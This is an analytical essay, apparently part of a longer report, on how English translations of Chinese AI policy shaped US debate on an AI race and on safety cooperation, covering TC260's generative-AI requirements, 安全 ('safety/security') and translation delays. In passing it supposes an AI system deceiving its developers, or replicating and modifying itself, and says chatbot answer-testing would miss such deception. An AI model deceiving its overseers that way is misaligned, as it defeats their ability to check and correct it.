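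The two positions are also more compatible than their advocates suggest. The Jamestown Foundation argues that deployment pays for frontier research and gives it political support, so evidence of a big adoption programme does not rule out an AGI programme. But a government can fund AGI research as one of many long-term bets without racing to reach AGI before anyone else. That is probably the best description of Chinese policy as these documents present it. Some state-backed laboratories aim at human-like intelligence, but applications receive far more official attention.

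### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission largely assumed that there was a race. The first recommendation in the technology chapter of its November 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project top priority for supplies. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which goes well beyond what "general-purpose AI" suggests.

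The recommendation has no endnotes, and the chapter's key findings do not mention AGI or cite any Chinese document, in CSET's translation or any other. They describe rapid Chinese progress with mixed success, an American lead in AI models, and numerous Chinese efforts to develop "advanced AI models". CSET's footnote came out two months later, but the 2022 and 2023 studies by Hannas and Chang and the Politburo's 2023 statement were already available.

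Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave a more general reason in an interview with Axios (2025). He said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and the United States had to be the first mover. At an event that May, according to The Washington Times (2025), he said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He may be right that China hides its best work, but translations of public documents have little bearing on that view, and someone who holds it will not abandon it on learning that a published plan says "general-purpose".

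The journalist Garrison Lovely replied on the day the report came out with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in Obsolete, accusing the Commission of calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". This is a fair description of the recommendation and the key findings. But the Commission overlooked evidence that would have helped its case, so the weakness of the evidence it cited does not show that China has no AGI programme.

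The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, raised an objection that would stand even if the evidence were better. If the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China but has no plan for using that lead, China catches up, and the American effort may have started the race it was supposed to win. Gwern asks advocates of a race to state what they would do with the lead.

CSET may have influenced this debate through means other than its translations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists CSET with RAND and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. That claim is about the institution and its contacts, and is not evidence that officials got the idea of a race from a translated document.

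### Evidence beyond the wording

More recent work relies less on what Beijing intends. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that talk of an "AI race" distracts from what Chinese systems can already do, such as assist cyberattacks. The report's roughly 200 endnotes include at least two CSET translations. One is a set of guidelines on AI standards, which Remler cites for China's target of helping to shape at least 20 international standards. The other is the official account of Xi's April 2025 speech. For the Five-Year Plan, Remler used Xinhua's Chinese text and an English draft from NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature. The report's main argument concerns the capabilities of Chinese models and does not depend on either CSET translation.

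A better translation can keep readers from treating every local contest in "general AI" as part of a pursuit of superintelligence, or from dismissing Zhu's institute as a software developer. But it does not show how much the Chinese government is willing to spend on a goal that the government mentions in one clause of a long plan.

Budgets would be better evidence, provided they separate research on general intelligence from spending that serves any kind of AI. Beijing's 2023 measures offered developers of large models subsidised computing power, but those models can be used for customer service as well as AGI research. State money for work with no early commercial use, such as brain-inspired systems, would be stronger evidence. So would a laboratory contract with human-level performance as its target, or a speech in which Xi set a date for reaching it. The LessWrong post predicted more concrete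 policy documents within months of the plan. If those documents assign money and deadlines to 通用人工智能, English readers will learn more from them than from further argument over the term.

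## Chinese AI safety rules in translation and the case for cooperation

Western researchers who hope that the United States and China can cooperate on AI risks often look for common ground in the rules China sets for its own developers. The rules are long and technical, and many of these researchers read them in English. Their findings therefore depend partly on how translators render 安全 (anquan), which covers both "safety" and "security".

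### "Safety", "security" and 安全

In English writing on AI, "safety" usually means preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, while "security" means protection against deliberate attack. Chinese regulators use 安全 for both. In February 2024 they published requirements for generative AI with an English title that used the word "security". CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), uses "safety" in the title and most of the text. According to a footnote in the translation, the drafters are mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, as opposed to "deliberate abuse or sabotage".

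This is only partly convincing. The requirements do cover unreliable medical information, but companies must also watch for cyberattacks and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, which sounds a lot like deliberate abuse. Much of the document is about a third thing, controlling what the public can read. The Chinese term for this is 内容安全, or "content security". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, used it to label the part of an AI test that covers politically sensitive and illegal material, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes. Few English readers would think of censorship on seeing "AI safety" or "AI security", so neither translation conveys this meaning well.

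CSET is not consistent either. In November 2025 it used "Safety Specifications" in the title of a draft standard on training data. Six months later, when it translated another standard that referred to the draft, it used "Security Specifications". Other translators vary too. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, used "safety" in the headline and "security" in the text. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, uses "security". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* generally writes "safety/security" when it translates the titles of its Chinese sources, which is clumsy but keeps both meanings.

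CSET's footnote warns readers about the problem, but some will never see it. AGORA, a CSET database of AI laws and standards, reprints the translation as plain text in its entry for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, with a notice that the copy may omit translators' notes.

### What the 2024 requirements contain

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the part of China's standards body that handles cybersecurity, wrote the requirements to support a 2023 regulation. Under that regulation, companies must test a generative AI service and submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet censor, before offering it to the public. The TC260 document specifies the tests. Its appendix lists 31 risks:

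| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the state's image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, endangering health |
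| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

Eight of the risks, about a quarter of the list, fall under core values. Three of them are plainly political: subversion, separatism and harm to the state's interests or image. Most democracies also worry about terrorism and ethnic hatred, though Chinese officials can interpret "false and harmful information" very broadly.

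The tests give political content more weight than the list of risks does. Each company must keep a library of keywords for filtering. The document recommends at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but suggests no minimum for the other three categories. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

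A company cannot pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept, which is harder than refusing to answer.

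Many of the remaining provisions would look familiar in Europe. Companies need consent to train on personal information and must let users keep their conversations out of training data in no more than four clicks. They must also assess whether their supply of chips and software is stable, a sensible precaution given American export controls.

One sentence in the general provisions has interested AI safety researchers more than all of this. It tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans or replicate or modify itself, and focus on AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks, so the prescribed tests do not cover them.

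### A clause that came and went

CSET has translated four versions of these rules, so readers can trace that sentence across them in English. The first draft, published in October 2023 and translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), does not contain it. TC260 added it in February 2024. By May 2024 the committee was turning the requirements into a more authoritative national standard, and the draft in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) does not contain the sentence. It is also absent from the main provisions of the final standard, which took effect in November 2025 and is translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

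The February 2024 version mentioned catastrophic risk and the final standard does not, so someone who read only one of them would get the wrong idea of whether China had considered including the subject in its rules for AI companies, or whether it had kept it. The drafters may have lost interest, or they may have decided that a national standard should contain only things a company can test. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the same committee discussed loss of control over AI and easier access to weapons of mass destruction in a voluntary framework in September 2024, four months after the draft that left out the sentence on catastrophic risk.

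The 31 risks remained in every revision. The final standard also tells companies to check their models for backdoors and adds rules for models that run on users' own devices. CSET praises its greater detail on personal data and copyright, but doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

CSET's summary of the May 2024 draft makes the standard seem more political than the text does. It describes the standard as focused mainly on content "the Communist Party finds objectionable", and the examples include defamation, bullying and copyright infringement, which many governments that have never censored chatbots also object to. The description is accurate for criticism of the party's monopoly on power, but someone who reads only the summary could mistake ordinary consumer protection for political control.

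### Data standards and ethics reviews

Two further drafts, both from April 2024, cover earlier stages of development. One sets rules for data labelling, which means tagging examples so that a model can learn from them. The final general standard gives some idea of what Chinese regulators want from labellers: training in the relevant laws, regular reassessment, and different people to label the data and review the labels. The other draft sets safety rules, including political controls, for the data used to train and fine-tune models. Its definition of safety includes physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, censoring content that criticises party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

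China's draft AI ethics measures of August 2025 would require universities, companies and research institutes to set up committees to review AI projects for discrimination, misuse of data and safety problems, according to CADE's *China proposes new rules for governing artificial intelligence ethics*. Approved projects would generally face another review within 12 months, or within six if they also needed a second opinion from outside experts. Committees would normally have 72 hours to complete an emergency review, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. The draft also promotes international exchange and cooperation on AI ethics. Advocates of cooperation can quote that line, although it contains no specific commitments.

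### How late the translations came

The Snapshot of safety standards that CSET published in December 2025 lists the Chinese and English dates of five documents.

| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI requirements | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 6½ months |
| Guidelines for writing AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
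| Draft on data labelling | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | Nearly 19 months |
| Draft on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | Just over 19 months |

The delays mattered most for the drafts. Comments on the draft national standard were due by 22 July 2024, according to Geopolitechs, and CSET's translation came out more than four months after that deadline. Geopolitechs had offered paying subscribers an English summary a week after the draft was released. China finalised the two data standards in April 2025, before CSET translated the drafts, but CSET could not find the full text of either final version, so the drafts were still the best evidence available. China caused some of the delay, because its standards body now often waits months before publishing the full text of a new standard.

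CSET has not become much faster since. Its translation of the final national standard is dated 28 May 2026, almost eleven months after TC260 put the Chinese text online and nearly seven months after the rules took effect. CSET took nine months to translate the draft ethics measures. By the time that translation was ready, ten government departments had issued the final measures, on 2 April 2026, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provided an unofficial English text of the final version before CSET finished its own translation.

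A historian of Chinese regulation will not mind waiting nine months for a reliable text with notes, but a company that has to comply with the rules or a diplomat preparing for talks about them will probably use another source.

### How safety researchers used them

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* shows both the value and the limits of the archive. It examines which Chinese institutions the American and British safety institutes might usefully talk to and recommends five, including TC260 for discussions of standards. It cites CSET's translation of the February 2024 requirements for the kinds of testing they prescribe and for their sentence on long-term risks. It cites the Chinese text of the May draft to show that this sentence was removed, because CSET's translation of that draft did not appear until December.

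The researchers searched Chinese government websites in Mandarin, so they could evidently have read the February document in Chinese too. CSET's translation saved them some work and let their readers check the claims, but the argument did not depend on it. It is unclear whether either safety institute approached TC260 because of the study.

The study's executive summary contains a small mistake that matters for anyone quoting it. It places the long-term risks in "an initial draft" of the requirements, while the more detailed sections correctly place them in the document that TC260 published in February 2024. A reader who trusts the summary will wrongly conclude that the committee dropped the sentence before publishing the requirements. Chinese companies were already preparing their assessments under a document that contained it.

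The study got its first leads from English-language specialists, among them Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its warning about 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security", also comes from Sheehan. Sheehan argues that when party documents call for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the phrase has historically referred more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to the technical safety of the systems. It is unclear how often Sheehan, Concordia AI or the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, relies on CSET's translations.

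### The case for and against cooperation

The best argument for cooperation is that China already has a system for testing AI before release. Companies build banks of test questions, sample the answers and report the results to a regulator that can keep a product off the market. China could begin carrying out an agreement on dangerous models by adding biological weapons to the list of risks it tests for, while a government without such a system would have to create one first.

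Some Chinese institutions have moved in that direction. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a test that covers whether AI models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that CAICT's benchmark checks for "anti-human inclinations", though the researchers were unsure what this measures. TC260's voluntary framework recommends working on international governance through the United Nations and the G20.

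Sceptics can answer that the existing system was built for censorship and would need more than a new category. A 90 per cent pass rate may be tolerable when the failures are rude or biased answers, but not when they are usable instructions for a biological weapon. Testing a chatbot's answers is also a poor way to detect whether an AI system is deceiving its developers, because a deceptive system would presumably give acceptable answers. China has the administrative machinery for safety testing, but these documents contain little of the science.

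Choosing a partner is also difficult. The Cyberspace Administration is the agency that can block a dangerous model, but the study advises the safety institutes against working with it because technical help could contribute directly to human rights abuses. TC260 is easier to talk to, but it only writes the standards, so Western governments would be discussing tests with people who cannot enforce them.

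Two governments can agree on a test for knowledge of nerve agents even if one of them also tests for insults to national heroes, so neither side needs to show that Beijing's motives are pure. The February 2024 sentence is useful evidence that Chinese drafters understood the catastrophic risks, but it was left out of the national standard, which counts against treating it as settled policy. The translated rules alone make a fairly good case for technical talks on specific tests, but they give little reason to expect Chinese regulators to restrain their most advanced developers.

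China's rules also figure in the debate over American regulation. In a June 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Helen Toner (then at CSET), Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that the rules burden Chinese developers, so American regulation need not give China the lead. The essay appeared four months before TC260 published the first draft of its requirements, so it cannot have drawn on CSET's translations of them. It is unclear whose translations of the earlier rules the essay relied on, though Ding himself translates from Chinese.

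The later translations support them on the burden. The 2024 requirements made companies keep their keywords and test questions up to date and get at least three signatures from people in charge on any self-assessment. The document also recommended, but did not require, updating the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. But Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the document, and DeepSeek joined them for the final standard, so the largest developers had some say in how heavy the burden would be. The burden has not kept Chinese companies from producing models that by some measures match American ones, often at a lower price.

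### The security minister's essay

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on the dangers of AI. Chen warned that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chen also described AI's growing ability to find flaws in computer systems and write software to exploit them. Chen accused countries with an advantage in AI of using national security as an excuse for technology controls.

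American AI companies also worry about automated hacking, so there is some common ground, but Chen expects much of the danger to come from foreign intelligence agencies and "hostile forces" using AI against China. Fear of a rival's AI can lead to an agreement on limits, as fear of a rival's missiles sometimes has, but it can equally lead a government to build more AI of its own. Chen leans towards building, treating innovation as the main driving force and 安全 as a baseline requirement.

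The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for a global slowdown in AI development and for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo also said that all parties should work together.

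Western coverage presented this as a refusal to slow down, as in the headline of Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Guo's quoted remarks were milder than a refusal. Guo objected to confrontation, and Amodei had tied the slowdown to keeping China behind, which no Chinese spokesperson was likely to welcome. Chen did not mention the American proposals, and Bloomberg found no sign that the timing was coordinated. President Trump had also played down calls for a slowdown that weekend, so the White House would not have accepted a Chinese offer to slow down.

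English readers did not have to wait for CSET this time, because David Cowhig posted a translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), on a personal blog the same day, and Bloomberg's account appeared within a day of the original. The state newspaper China Daily followed on 16 September with *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls for a system to control "AI security risks", whereas China Daily's summary has only "risks related to artificial intelligence", which sounds closer to what Western safety researchers have been asking for.
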